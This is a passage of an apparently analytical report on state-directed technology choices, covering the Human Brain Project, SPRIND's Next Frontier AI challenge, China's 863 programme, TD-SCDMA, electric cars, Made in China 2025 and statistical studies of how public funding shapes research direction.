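The project was in crisis within a year. In 2014 Markram and the two other members of the executive committee cut much of the research on cognitive neuroscience, which studies how the brain produces abilities such as memory and attention. A network of 18 laboratories left the project. In July more than 150 scientists signed an open letter to the Commission that criticised the project's management and scientific direction and called for an independent review before the second round of funding. The number of signatories later rose to several hundred.

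The project's board of directors agreed to mediation in September 2014. A committee of 27 people from inside and outside the project reported the following March. It recommended fewer and more achievable goals, the return of cognitive neuroscience, and open calls that would let new groups join. It also told the consortium to describe its mission more accurately. The board had already voted in February to replace the three-person executive committee with a larger body.

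The Commission released the money in four phases, and the approach of the second gave the critics a deadline and some bargaining power. The reorganisation shifted the project's purpose from simulating a whole brain towards tools that many neuroscientists could use. The project continued until 2023, with further changes of leadership between 2016 and 2020.

The project's main result was EBRAINS, an online collection of data, models and software for brain research. It includes an atlas with maps of more than 200 brain areas. Researchers also built personalised brain models to help surgeons find where epileptic seizures begin, and a clinical trial recruited 356 patients in France to test them. The project also developed two computers, SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS, whose circuits work somewhat like networks of brain cells.

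Pipa and colleagues conclude that the project transformed parts of brain research. They report that it exceeded nine of its 15 performance targets, particularly those for the number of institutions using or contributing to EBRAINS. These figures show that people found the platform useful, but they are little evidence of whether the original idea was sound. On that question, Pipa and colleagues acknowledge that scientists still don't fully understand the brain, and that large cell-level models need more computing power than most researchers can get. Yves Frégnac, a neuroscientist who took part, complained of seeing only "bits of the brain".

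Markram therefore failed to reach his public goal, but the project largely achieved the more modest aim in its application. The EU can take credit for EBRAINS, since no company or single university was likely to build it. But the United States and Japan started large brain projects at about the same time, so wider interest in the brain would probably have grown anyway. So far, the choice looks like a poor path to more capable computers. Over the same ten years, AI advanced through neural networks that run on graphics chips and whose units are extremely simplified versions of brain cells. Nobody can say what else neuroscientists would have discovered with €607 million in smaller grants. The early cuts to cognitive neuroscience show one kind of loss, though, because the project dropped this work in favour of a central vision and later had to bring it back.

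In March 2023, the Commission rejected a request for €38 million to continue EBRAINS. It then reopened the call and funded the work from January 2024.

### Germany's bet on what follows LLMs

Germany has since tried a faster method. SPRIND, a federal agency founded in 2019 and modelled partly on DARPA, announced its Next Frontier AI Challenge in December 2025. The aim, as SPRIND stated in *Leapfrogging Our Way to European Sovereignty in AI* (2025), is to create at least three European companies that build leading AI models without joining the current race in LLMs. Ten teams started work in July 2026, and SPRIND will reduce their number in stages:

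| Stage | Length | Teams | Maximum per team | Maximum total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 months | 10 | €3 million | €30 million |
| 2 | 8 months | 6 | €8 million | €48 million |
| 3 | 9 months | 3 | €15.5 million | €46.5 million |

The total is €124.5 million, close to the published budget of €125 million. About three quarters of it is for teams that pass the first review, so SPRIND can test many ideas before it spends most of the money. An international jury decides who continues. At least four of the ten teams must leave after seven months, whereas a European consortium can often survive a weak review.

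SPRIND calls the challenge technology-agnostic, but it rules some designs out. The Next Web's *SPRIND opens applications for €125M competition to build Europe’s first frontier AI* (2026) reports that the exclusions include copies of existing models, small improvements to transformers, and plans that rely mainly on making models larger. The policy is neutral between possible successors to today's LLMs but deliberately steers teams away from the established approach.

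To qualify, each team had to propose an approach that promised at least a tenfold improvement on one important measure. SPRIND's *Ten Teams Selected for Next Frontier AI* (2026) gives data efficiency, energy use and the ability to keep learning as examples. Neither these examples nor SPRIND's descriptions of the winning projects mention interpretability or control. The projects include models that learn how the physical world behaves, systems that analyse live measurements, and networks trained on the internal numbers of other networks. The suggested directions included neuro-symbolic AI, but as a possible route to more capable systems. By contrast, Britain's research agency ARIA has made safety guarantees the purpose of one of its AI programmes.

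A team could perhaps have promised AI that was ten times easier to understand, but it would have had to invent a unit to measure this. The tenfold threshold therefore favoured qualities that engineers already know how to measure, such as energy use.

It is too early to say whether SPRIND has influenced the field, since the challenge ends in the autumn of 2028. The challenge's short stages should limit spending on bad ideas, but they may also eliminate ideas that take longer to show results. Few early supporters of neural networks could have shown convincing evidence within seven months. The winners will also need much more money. SPRIND plans to help each of them raise up to €1 billion, partly from private investors, who will then have a large say in which designs survive.

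In July 2025 the Commission proposed a larger budget of €175 billion for the EU's next framework programme, which will run from 2028 to 2034. It included "next generation AI" among the programme's possible "moonshots", large projects that would combine European, national and private money. That phrase doesn't specify a design, so officials will have to decide in the later work programmes and calls whether to invite competing designs and whether to score them on anything besides performance.

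## Did China's industrial plans choose technologies or scale them up?

China's government can favour a design in more ways than a research agency can. It owns the country's largest phone company, decides which firms may run networks or build cars, and can count on city governments to buy what local factories make. It used these powers to back a home-grown mobile phone standard, which disappointed, and battery-electric cars, which now sell in the millions. In computing, its planners first followed Japan's Fifth Generation project, but dropped that approach while the Japanese were still building their machines.

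### From intelligent machines to parallel ones

In March 1986 four senior scientists urged China's leaders to speed up high-tech research, and Deng Xiaoping personally approved the resulting programme, according to *National High-tech R&D Program (863 Program)*, from China's Ministry of Science and Technology. The programme, named 863 after the date of the proposal, covered fields from biotechnology to new materials, and one of its themes was the intelligent computer.

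Fu (2009), in *The Dawning High-performance Computer*, says the planners originally wanted a Japanese-style intelligent computer built to run Prolog. In practice the research was much looser than ICOT's. Kahaner (1991), in *Computing and related S&T activities in China (PRC)*, found Chinese researchers working on expert systems, neural networks, Chinese character recognition and, above all, fuzzy logic, a way of reasoning with degrees of truth. The information technology part of the programme had about 300 projects at 80 organisations. By September 1990 the government listed 47 results in intelligent computing and rated 12 of them as world-class, but only five had spread into practical use. Kahaner warned that official summaries tended to present the projects too favourably.

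Much of the programme aimed to keep up with foreign research. Jiang Xinsong, who led its work on automation, called it a "tracking plan" in an article that JPRS, the US government's translation service, reprinted in *Science & Technology China* (1990).

In March 1990 the programme's computing experts set up a national centre for intelligent computers in Beijing, under Li Guojie. Li's research was close to the Fifth Generation's, but the experts studied where the industry was heading and rejected the Prolog machine. Computer makers had settled on common standards, and the experts thought a machine outside those standards had little future. They decided to build general-purpose parallel computers from processors anyone could buy, and to add intelligence through software.

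Fu gives four reasons for their choice of a server with several processors. It offered more performance for the money than the minicomputers and mainframes of the time, and no foreign company yet dominated the technology. The hardest part was software, which China could produce more easily than advanced chips. Finally, one successful machine could lead to a family of related machines. These reasons come from material supplied by Li's institute, so the decision may have been less orderly than it sounds.

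The 863 Programme provided 2 million yuan for the first machine, Dawning 1, in 1992. Parts and tools were hard to get in China, so Li sent five engineers to Silicon Valley. They came home after 11 months with partly tested circuit boards. Chinese supercomputers of the 1980s had taken five or six years to develop. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Dawning 1* (2024) describes the machine as China's first computer in which several processors shared one memory on equal terms.

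Few customers used the early Dawning machines. The engineers had modified the operating system, so programs that customers had bought abroad would not run. ICOT had similarly cut itself off from other people's software, but Li's team could fix the problem because its processors were standard. Li ruled that the team must leave the operating system on each processor unit unchanged and write only the software that joined the units together. Later models sold much better, and in 2004 one ranked tenth among the world's fastest computers.

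By the mid-1990s, little of the original theme remained except the centre's name. NCIC's own account, *National Research Center for Intelligent Computing System*, lists parallel computers as the centre's main work, with character recognition and machine translation as applications to run on them.

The choice was good and cost very little. It had no visible effect on the direction of computing worldwide, because American companies were already moving towards large numbers of ordinary processors. China would probably have built supercomputers without the 863 Programme, since a military university had finished one in 1983. The programme's experts did well to abandon the official goal before factories, staff and customers depended on it.

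### A phone standard of China's own

Third-generation (3G) networks brought usable internet access to mobile phones. Most countries adopted one of two standards, W-CDMA or CDMA2000, and the American company Qualcomm held many of the important patents for both. China developed another standard, TD-SCDMA, which the International Telecommunication Union accepted alongside them.

Marukawa (2010), in *Chinese Innovations in Mobile Telecommunications*, traces the idea to a company rather than a ministry. Two Chinese engineers founded the company in Austin, Texas, in 1995 and were working on an antenna that could aim its signal at a particular phone. A visiting delegation from China's telecommunications ministry was impressed and offered them research money if they formed a joint venture with the ministry's own academy. Their first product was a cheap way to connect rural telephones without cables,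 and the developers proposed a version for 3G only later.

The letters TD stand for "time division". The two rival standards use one band of radio frequencies for sending and another of the same width for receiving. TD-SCDMA uses a single band and switches rapidly between sending and receiving. This suits internet users, who receive far more than they send. If an operator has 10 megahertz of spectrum, the rival standards reserve 5 for downloads, however little anyone uploads. A time-division network can give downloads 80 per cent of the time, which is worth

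10 × 0.8 = 8 megahertz,

or 60 per cent more, ignoring the small loss from switching.

The government supported TD-SCDMA at every stage. It gave the joint venture 20 million yuan and later put 700 million yuan into a fund for an alliance of manufacturers. The manufacturers passed this money to Datang, the state-owned company in charge of development, as patent fees. The ministry reserved 155 megahertz of spectrum for time-division systems, while the two foreign standards shared 180. It also refused to license any 3G service until the Chinese technology was ready, which delayed 3G in China until 2009, eight years after Japan. It assigned the standard to China Mobile, which had more than 500 million customers and reportedly would have preferred W-CDMA.

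Sales were still slow. A consultancy affiliated with the ministry had forecast 34 million users in 2010, but there were 8 million by the end of April, and some had only accepted a free home telephone that used the network. China Mobile offered 28 TD-SCDMA handsets, while China Unicom offered 94 for W-CDMA, because foreign manufacturers had been making those for years. Established designs have this advantage in Arthur's model, and it persisted here even though the government had kept the rival standards out of China for years.

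By February 2013 TD-SCDMA had about 104 million users, or 40 per cent of China's 3G customers. China Mobile, which ran the TD-SCDMA network, was then taking about half of the three national operators' revenue, so it was doing worse in 3G than overall.

Caixin Global's *China Mobile's Dead End on the 3G Highway* (2014) put the company's total investment in TD-SCDMA at about 200 billion yuan, nearly 280 times the 720 million yuan in research money that Marukawa records. China Mobile would have had to build some kind of 3G network anyway, so the extra cost of choosing TD-SCDMA was much smaller than the total. But the comparison shows that a research budget may include little of the cost of a technology choice. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's journal, concluded from the episode that policy alone could not close the gap for a latecomer.

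Marukawa argues that the delay in moving to 3G also had an unplanned effect, which was to give small handset makers in Shenzhen more time to master the technology. There were around a thousand of these companies, and they made cheap phones for the older GSM networks, often illegally, with ready-made chips and software from the Taiwanese company MediaTek. They sold about 70 million phones in China in 2008 alone. Some of the phones had features that the big brands lacked, such as room for two SIM cards, or speakers loud enough for a farmer to hear across a field.

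The state almost certainly created TD-SCDMA's market, because the operator that used it wanted a different standard. TD-SCDMA looks like a poor choice of 3G standard but a better guess about where radio technology was going. Most 5G networks use time division in their main frequency bands, and their antennas aim signals at individual users. Chinese manufacturers gained experience with both techniques through TD-SCDMA. But engineers elsewhere were also developing them, and Japan had used such antennas in a simpler phone system since 1998. The industry would very likely have adopted both techniques without TD-SCDMA.

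### Why electric cars went better

China's electric car policy also began in the 863 Programme, which set aside about 880 million yuan in 2001 for hybrids, battery-electric cars and fuel-cell cars (which make electricity from hydrogen). It also paid for work on the batteries, motors and control systems that all three need, so officials did not yet have to know which design would win.

The government later narrowed the choice. In 2010 it began to subsidise private buyers in a few pilot cities, paying 3,000 yuan for each kilowatt-hour of battery capacity, up to 60,000 yuan for a battery-electric car and 50,000 for a plug-in hybrid, which has an engine and a battery that can be charged from the mains. An ordinary hybrid, whose small battery charges only while driving, could get 3,000 at most. A technology-neutral subsidy would have rewarded fuel savings rather than battery size. In 2012 a national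 plan made electric drive the industry's main direction.

The commercial case for the choice was that nobody yet led in battery-electric cars, whereas Chinese carmakers were decades behind foreign ones in petrol engines and Toyota was far ahead in hybrids. Much of what the established companies knew about engines would also lose its value in a switch to electric cars. China's wider record fits this reasoning. Rhodium Group's *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?* found that Chinese companies advanced most in industries that needed a lot of capital, had a large and often state-supported market, or had no established world leader. Electric cars met all three conditions. TD-SCDMA had the state-supported market, but it faced two established standards.

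Local governments ran many of the experiments. A national scheme that began in 2009 paid cities to put electric buses, taxis and other public vehicles on the road. By the end of 2012 it had put only about 27,000 vehicles on the road across 25 cities, but some cities persisted. By the end of 2017, Shenzhen had replaced its entire fleet of more than 16,000 buses with electric ones, many of them from BYD, a private company based there. Shanghai gave buyers of electric cars free licence plates, which cost other drivers tens of thousands of yuan at auction. Hefei invested 7 billion yuan in the carmaker NIO in 2020, when NIO was nearly out of money.

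The same system encouraged waste and favouritism. Many cities wrote their rules to suit local manufacturers. In 2016 the finance ministry found that five companies had falsely claimed about 1 billion yuan in subsidies, some of it for vehicles they had never built. From 2015 to 2019 the national government also kept a list of approved battery makers. The list left out the leading Korean companies, and their exclusion helped Chinese suppliers such as CATL to grow.

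Private companies did much of the engineering. BYD made phone batteries before it made cars, and CATL grew out of a company that made batteries for electronic devices. The large state-owned carmakers, which earned good profits from joint ventures with foreign brands, moved more slowly. In 2019 Tesla opened a factory in Shanghai without a Chinese partner, which put more pressure on all these companies.

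In 2024 Chinese manufacturers sold about 12.9 million "new energy vehicles", the official term for battery-electric, plug-in hybrid and fuel-cell vehicles, which made up about 41 per cent of all their vehicle sales. About two fifths of these new energy vehicles were plug-in hybrids, bought by drivers who wanted a battery without giving up the engine. Only about 5,000 were fuel-cell vehicles, although the government had supported them from the beginning. Officials had picked the right general direction, but buyers had a large say in which type of vehicle succeeded.

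There is strong evidence that the state influenced the growth of China's electric car industry. China now buys more than half of the world's electric cars. In Japan, battery-electric and plug-in hybrid cars made up less than 3 per cent of sales in 2024. Japan also has skilled battery makers, but its carmakers preferred conventional hybrids. Better and cheaper lithium batteries would have helped electric cars everywhere even without Chinese state support, but sales in China would probably have grown later and less. The growth of the Chinese market also made batteries cheaper for everyone.

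Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated that government support for electric vehicles totaled about $230 billion from 2009 to 2023, much of it tax relief for buyers. Rhodium Group reports that China's industrial policies left carmakers and battery makers with far more capacity than the country could use. Ordinary hybrids might have saved fuel sooner, especially while most of China's electricity came from coal, but the subsidies gave companies little reason to build them. In hindsight, the choice of electric vehicles still looks good for the industry and, as China's electricity gets cleaner, for the climate.

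Drivers could compare battery-electric cars with petrol ones and keep buying petrol cars if they preferred. Dozens of manufacturers competed, so weak designs failed without bringing down the whole policy. The government assigned the TD-SCDMA standard to one operator and delayed the alternatives, which removed the comparison that might have exposed the standard's weaknesses earlier.

### Made in China 2025

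In 2015 the government announced Made in China 2025, a ten-year plan to move the country from cheap manufacturing to advanced technology. It covered ten sectors: information technology, robotics and machine tools, aerospace, ships, railways, energy-saving and new energy vehicles, power equipment, farm machinery, new materials, and medicines and medical devices. A separate roadmap set detailed targets for technology, market share and self-sufficiency. By 2025, for example, Chinese suppliers were to provide 70 per cent of core components and basic materials.

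Most of these targets concerned who would make a product. An industrial robot from a Chinese factory counted as a success even if it worked just like a Japanese or German one. New energy vehicles were an exception because the plan favoured a particular technology as well as Chinese manufacturers, but supporting that technology was already government policy.

Foreign governments objected strongly. In 2018 the United States imposed tariffs on $50 billion worth of Chinese goods, citing industries in the plan. Chinese officials soon stopped using the plan's name, but the support continued under other names.

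In a 2024 paper, Guangwei Li and Lee Branstetter tested whether Made in China 2025 had made companies more innovative, using data on 1,657 listed manufacturers from 2011 to 2018. *Has "Made in China 2025" Caused China's Manufacturing Firms to Be More Productive?*, from Stanford's SCCEI, a research centre on China's economy, summarises the paper. Li and Branstetter counted a company as part of the plan if its annual report mentioned Made in China 2025. They also used a narrower group of companies that both mentioned the plan and reported money connected with it.

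Companies in the plan were larger, more productive and more active in research than other companies, but most of these differences predated 2015. After the plan began, they received slightly more innovation subsidies than similar companies, but no more in total. Their research spending rose as a share of sales. Li and Branstetter found no clear gain in productivity or in Chinese, American or European patents.

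Rhodium Group judged the plan's results more favourably. It found that Chinese companies had gained market share from established foreign ones in every targeted sector and had become globally competitive in electric cars, high-speed rail, ships, drones and several other products. China still depended on foreign companies for the most advanced chips, commercial aircraft, many medicines and high-end machine tools. Sixty-two per cent of the foreign companies surveyed expected their Chinese competitors to catch up within five to ten years.

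Rhodium Group, a research firm, prepared its review for the US Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business lobby. The Chamber calls the review independent, but the Chamber has campaigned against the plan since 2017, and its members compete with the companies the plan supports. Some of the evidence comes from interviews and surveys of those members. They know a lot about their Chinese competitors, but they also have an interest in showing that Chinese subsidies are large and effective.

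The two assessments can both be right because they measure different things. Suppose a city pays people to buy electric cars. Every carmaker benefits, whether or not it mentions Made in China 2025. If sales in both groups rise from 100 to 150, a comparison between them shows no effect, while a review of the sector shows growth of 50 per cent. Li and Branstetter's comparison companies received just as much in total subsidies as the companies in the plan. Their study is therefore good evidence that belonging to this plan added little, but it does not measure what China's industrial policy achieved as a whole.

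The study also leaves out Huawei and the drone maker DJI, two of China's most successful technology companies, because they are not listed on the stock market. It ends in 2018, only three years after the plan was announced, and research often takes longer than that to raise productivity. New energy vehicles were still less than 5 per cent of vehicle sales in China that year.

Reviews of whole sectors have the opposite weakness, because they can credit a plan with growth that would have happened anyway. By Rhodium Group's figures, China's share of the world's manufacturing rose from 14 per cent in 2008 to 26 per cent in 2015, before Made in China 2025 could have had any effect. Rhodium Group describes the later surge in industrial capability as "tied directly" to the plan, but such figures cannot prove that link. It is safer to conclude that China's policies as a whole helped its companies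 catch up, and that this plan mostly continued what earlier plans had begun.

The cost went beyond subsidies. SCCEI puts China's total spending on industrial policy at between 1.7 and 5 per cent of GDP. Rhodium Group describes "profound waste" as local governments copied each other's projects, and notes that economy-wide productivity growth stalled over the same decade. China also supported household consumption much less than factories. These losses are hard to attribute to a single plan, but they help explain how Chinese companies won markets while the economy slowed.

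### Several paths to AI

AI was not one of Made in China 2025's ten sectors. It got its own plan in July 2017, when the State Council set the goal of making China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. The transformer had been introduced only a month earlier, and the plan did not single out language models. The plan was closer to a catalogue of promising research than to a choice between paradigms. It listed eight areas of basic theory, including advanced machine learning, brain-inspired computing, swarms of cooperating machines, and systems that combine human and machine intelligence.

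Later in 2017 the science ministry named companies to lead particular applications: Baidu for self-driving cars, Alibaba for city management, Tencent for medical imaging and iFlytek for speech. None of these had much to do with the general-purpose chatbots that dominated the industry five years later.

The government has since supported several alternatives to LLMs. The best known comes from the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), which Song-Chun Zhu founded in 2020 with state support after many years as a professor in Los Angeles. Zhu compares LLMs to parrots, which repeat what they have heard many times, and wants to build something more like a crow, which can work out how to crack a nut by dropping it in front of passing cars. BIGAI therefore tries to give its systems goals, values and a sense of cause and effect, so they can learn from little data. In 2024 it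 presented Tong Tong, a virtual child that looks for things to do in a simulated home. BIGAI said Tong Tong had the abilities of a three- or four-year-old.

Embodied AI learns by acting in a real or simulated world. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have documented the largest attempt to apply it, in Wuhan. The city is introducing such systems in industry, commerce and public administration, partly so that they can learn from real-world data. The researchers point out that the same systems would help officials supervise residents. Other Chinese laboratories work on brain-inspired AI. In 2019 a team at Tsinghua University presented Tianjic, a chip that combined circuits modelled on brain cells with ordinary neural networks, and used it to steer a riderless bicycle.

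None of these projects has come close to the results of China's LLM companies. By late 2026 companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot were making the strongest LLMs that anyone could download, some months behind the best American models. People around the world use them to write text and software, while Tong Tong remains a research demonstration. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because BIGAI has a different aim and far less computing power than the large companies, and embodied AI may prove more valuable in robots than on a screen. But many robot makers now build their control systems on models trained much as LLMs are, so even in robots the alternative approach may end up as an addition to LLM methods.

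China's leading LLM companies did not follow a design chosen by the state. A hedge fund in Hangzhou paid for DeepSeek, whose engineers used the transformer, as other companies did, and found ways to train it more cheaply. The state helped indirectly by paying for the universities that trained the engineers. In 2018 the science ministry and the city of Beijing also backed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which in 2021 produced Wu Dao 2.0, one of the largest language models of its time. Researchers from that project went on to lead Zhipu and Moonshot, two of China's best-known LLM companies.

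The government therefore hedged by funding research on both language models and alternatives to them, then followed the companies' lead once LLMs had proved successful. In August 2025 the State Council issued its "AI Plus" policy, which aims to spread AI through the whole economy without prescribing a design. CSET's researchers see the variety of China's research as an advantage if LLMs stop improving, and some Americans now want their own government to respond by funding alternatives. Nobody has published a reliable total for what China spends on each approach, so it is hard to say whether the hedge is serious. It may be worth having as insurance even if BIGAI's ideas never succeed, but it has not influenced the field so far.

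The state has steered more firmly in hardware, where American export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy. In April 2026 Sugon, the company that grew out of the Dawning project, opened a computing cluster for scientific AI with 60,000 Chinese-made accelerator chips. Lin's *Forty Years of the 863 Programme*, a report for the news site Huanqiu, describes the whole cluster, from the chips to the software platform, as developed in China and "controllable". The 2017 plan had also called for AI that was safe, reliable and controllable. In Sugon's case, "controllable" means that no foreign supplier can cut China off from the technology. It doesn't imply that the people who run an AI system can understand or correct it.

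## What do statistical studies show about public money and the direction of research?

The history of a single programme can show how officials made a choice, but not whether the result was typical. Economists have therefore compared thousands of patents, companies and scientists with and without public money. They have good evidence that public money changes what people work on, at least for a while, but much less evidence that it changes which design a whole field adopts.

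### Government patents and AI's main path

*The direction of technical change in AI* (Iori, Martinelli and Mina, 2021) examined 114,670 AI patents that the US patent office granted between 1976 and 2019. Government agencies held 929 of them, and the navy held far more than any other agency. A total of 3,597 patents acknowledged government funding, mostly for work by companies and universities.

Patents cite the earlier patents they build on, so citations link them into chains. Iori and colleagues scored each patent by the number of chains that run through it:

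score = chains leading to the patent × chains leading on from it

If three chains of earlier patents lead to a patent and five lead from it to the newest ones, its score is 3 × 5 = 15. A patent can score highly with few direct citations if the patents that cite it become important. Two 1980s patents from Bell Labs and IBM covered the use of hidden Markov models in speech recognition. They drew fewer than 200 citations in thirty years, although the technique transformed the field.

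Patents held by government agencies scored 868 per cent higher on average than other patents from the same subfield and the same stage of AI's development. The gap was still 634 per cent after Iori and colleagues allowed for university ownership and for government funding of outside research. For patents by government-funded companies and universities, the corresponding figures were 165 and 57 per cent.

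The advantage was largest among early patents. On a logarithmic scale, the estimated advantage of an agency's patent is

4.32 − 0.23 × (number of steps along the longest chain of citations leading to it),

which falls to zero after about 19 steps. Iori and colleagues conclude that public money mattered most at the start and that private research later took over.

Agencies may have chosen subjects that were going to matter anyway. To check this, Iori and colleagues paired each government patent with a private one from the same subfield and stage, and the gap between the two groups grew. But two patents in the same subfield can still differ greatly in promise, so the pairing doesn't rule out this explanation.

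They also tried an instrumental variable, which means looking for changes in funding that had nothing to do with AI's prospects. They used the number of defence patents in the same technical field a year earlier, on the reasoning that defence research follows world politics. The resulting estimates run from 46 to 102 on the logarithmic scale, against 1 to 2.3 in the ordinary comparison. Taken literally, even the lowest means that government funding multiplies a patent's score by

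e^46 ≈ 10^20,

which is more than the 3.2 × 10^19 chains in the whole network. The true effect cannot be that large. Defence research may have clustered in fields that were central to AI for other reasons, in which case this check cannot separate the effect of the money from the effect of the field.

The finding also depends on how one measures influence. Government-backed patents generally received fewer direct citations than others. Iori and colleagues take this as a sign that citation counts miss long-run influence, but a sceptic could see it as a reason to doubt the score.

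Patents are also a partial record of AI research, because many of the ideas behind today's neural networks spread through scientific papers and free software instead. The densest part of the network concerns speech recognition, and its later stages lead to voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa.

A perfect score would show that later inventors built on a patent, but it would leave open the main question of whether they would have taken a different path without it. If the navy had not patented a way of recognising speech, a company might have patented nearly the same method a year later.

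### After countries adopted AI policies

In *Innovation Policy and Inventors' Productivity*, Liu, Moshirian and colleagues studied what happened to inventors after their governments began to support AI. They collected 188 national AI policies from 42 countries and about 1.57 million AI patent filings from 2006 to 2019. They compared inventors in countries that had adopted a policy with those in similar countries that had not.

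After a country introduced a policy, its patenting still grew, but more slowly, and its inventors fell behind those elsewhere in both the number of patents and how often others cited them. Liu and colleagues suggest that public support drew inventors into more novel projects, which take longer and fail more often. The novel projects were more likely either to get no citations or to be among the most-cited 1 per cent. Governments tended to favour novel work and successful inventors, but often missed the projects that turned out best.

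This is some evidence that public support can change the kind of research people do. But inventors also concentrated on a narrower set of technical domains after a policy began, which is less encouraging for a government that wants to keep several designs in development.

The policies included strategies, grants, regulations and access to computers, so it is hard to tell from the comparison which of them mattered. Countries also choose when to act, and one that fears falling behind may act early. The patent data end in 2019, two years after China published its national AI plan, so slow projects had little time to succeed. The patent categories are also broad. "Vision" and "speech", for example, describe what a system does and can include both neural networks and hand-written rules.

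### Naming a product or asking for ideas

The US Air Force provided a better test of how precisely officials should specify what they want. It pays small companies for research through the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme. In its conventional calls, it names a product, such as a conductive coating to replace silver paint on advanced aircraft. In 2018 it added open calls, in which companies could propose any technology they thought the air force might need.

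*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) studied 2,283 companies that applied for an SBIR award between 2017 and 2019 and had never won one before. Evaluators scored each proposal independently, and the available budget set the pass mark. Companies just above and just below the mark were very similar, so later differences between them probably came from the award.

| Later outcome | Average chance across the sample | Increase from winning an open award |
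|---|---|---|
| Military contract outside SBIR | 17% | 11.4 percentage points |
| Venture capital investment | 7% | 12 percentage points |
| Patent | 11% | 8.9 percentage points |
| Highly original patent | 4% | 7 percentage points |

Winning a conventional award did not improve a company's chances of any of these, even though conventional awards were larger (about $150,000, compared with about $50,000 for open awards). It did make the company more likely to win further SBIR awards. Officials had long worried about "SBIR mills", companies that live on such awards and seldom sell anything.

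The results of a call seem to depend on its wording as well as on who answers it. Open calls attracted younger companies, many from places such as Silicon Valley, but Howell and colleagues found that open awards also helped companies that had earlier applied to conventional calls. Winning a conventional call did lead to more patents when the call was less specific.

The measures of success favor some technologies over others. Venture capitalists look for products with large markets, so they are unlikely to fund a coating that the air force badly needs but nobody else will buy. A later military contract also counted as a success even if it was for a different technology. Rathje worked for the air force, and Howell served the Defense Department as an unpaid government employee for the research, though the scoring and outcomes come from records that are hard to manipulate.

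SBTC (2022), a trade group for small technology contractors, objected that an earlier version of the study did not compare the open calls with the traditional programme. The 2024 version makes that comparison. SBTC's members had an interest in the traditional programme, since many of them relied on it. In 2022 Congress required every part of the Defense Department with an SBIR programme to hold open calls.

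These results count against specifying a product too narrowly, but an open call gives up most of the government's ability to steer research. The air force's open calls did not state the result wanted, which a technology-neutral policy would do. If a government wanted AI that people could control more easily but asked only for good ideas, most companies would probably offer what they were already developing. The less specific conventional calls did better than the narrow ones, and they come closest to testing a policy that states the result and lets companies choose the design.

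### The price of a new topic

Changing what established scientists study can be expensive. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of medical research, lets most scientists propose their own topics, but it also sets money aside for subjects it chooses, such as brain tumours in children, and calls for proposals on them. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) used 453 of these calls, issued from 2006 to 2009, to estimate what it costs to get a scientist to change topics.

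Myers compared each funding call with the earlier publications of scientists who might apply. They mostly applied for work like what they already did, which suggests that moving them into new areas is expensive. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), similarity to past work mattered far more than the money on offer. Being in the top 1 per cent for similarity had about 100 times the effect on applications of being at the 80th percentile.

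A typical call offered $2 million to $3 million in total. Myers (2019), in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, estimated that a scientist would need to expect roughly $4 million before changing 30 per cent of their work. At that price, moving 250 scientists would cost $1 billion, about as much as DARPA's whole Strategic Computing programme. But that sum would also pay for research, and Myers found that targeted calls may attract more productive scientists, which could more than offset the extra cost.

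Myers also tested whether the change lasted by comparing scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. Winners published more, and their papers were closer to the chosen topic, but both effects faded within four to five years. A temporary grant of this size was therefore not usually enough to keep scientists on a new topic.

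The main weakness of this evidence for AI is that all these scientists worked in medicine, where changing topic can mean new equipment, new staff and years of training. A computer scientist may be able to try a different design in months. Myers also had to infer the price from who applied, because no agency had offered scientists money just to switch.

### The wartime exception

A far larger programme did have lasting effects. From 1940 to 1945, the US Office of Scientific Research and Development signed more than 2,200 research contracts with companies and universities, worth over $9 billion in today's money. The contracts covered many fields, including radar, early computing, rockets and penicillin. At the height of the war, the government was paying for the research behind nearly one in eight US patents.

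Gross and Sampat (2020), in *America, Jump-started*, matched the contracts to US patents from 1930 to 1970. They compared clusters (one technology in one county) that had followed similar trends before the war but received different amounts of wartime support. By 1970 the most heavily supported clusters produced 40 to 50 per cent more patents a year than those without support. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, the centre of radar research, inventors filed ten times as many electronics patents in 1960 as before the war.

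Gross and Sampat compared American patents with British and French ones to see whether the United States as a whole had changed direction. A worldwide move into electronics should have shifted all three countries alike. By 1970, American patenting had grown over 50 per cent more than foreign patenting in the quarter of technologies with the most wartime funding, and the United States had moved towards electronics and communications.

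Later government research money did not explain why the effect lasted. Companies moved to the places where wartime research had been concentrated, new ones started there, and inventors learned from each other. This pattern is close to what Arthur's model predicts when a large early push starts a self-reinforcing process.

A world war is very different from an ordinary research programme. Britain and France suffered far more damage than the United States, so comparing the countries may exaggerate the American gain, and Cold War orders for military electronics may have helped to sustain it. The categories are also too broad to reveal choices between designs. Electronics includes both valves and the transistors that replaced them, so the result shows that Americans worked more on electronics, but not that wartime officials chose between the two.

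### Has AI research narrowed?

Companies also influence what researchers study, and in AI they now have much more money and computing power than universities. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) asked whether the field had become less varied as companies' role in it grew. They collected 110,000 AI papers from arXiv, a website where researchers post their work, and used software to identify each paper's topics from its words. They measured how widely the papers were spread across topics.

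By these measures, variety had stopped growing and in some respects declined. Papers with company authors were less varied than academic ones, largely because a few big technology companies published a lot on a narrow range of subjects. Company researchers concentrated on neural networks that needed large amounts of data and computation. They did less work on symbolic AI, other statistical methods, health, and the social effects of AI. Smaller universities and research groups helped keep academic research more varied.

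The arXiv data could make the field look narrower than it was if neural network researchers started posting there sooner than others. But Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026), in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, found a similar pattern in 494,311 conference and journal papers from 1990 to 2021. They sorted the papers into 150 topics, which became more equal in size until about 2012, when researchers began turning to neural networks, and less equal after that.

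The trend has since become much stronger in language research. *LLLMs* (2025) reports that by late 2024 three quarters of the papers at ACL, a leading conference on language technology, were about LLMs. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) covers five major AI research venues from 2017 to 2025 and shows that the number of ACL papers on many older, more specialised topics stopped growing.

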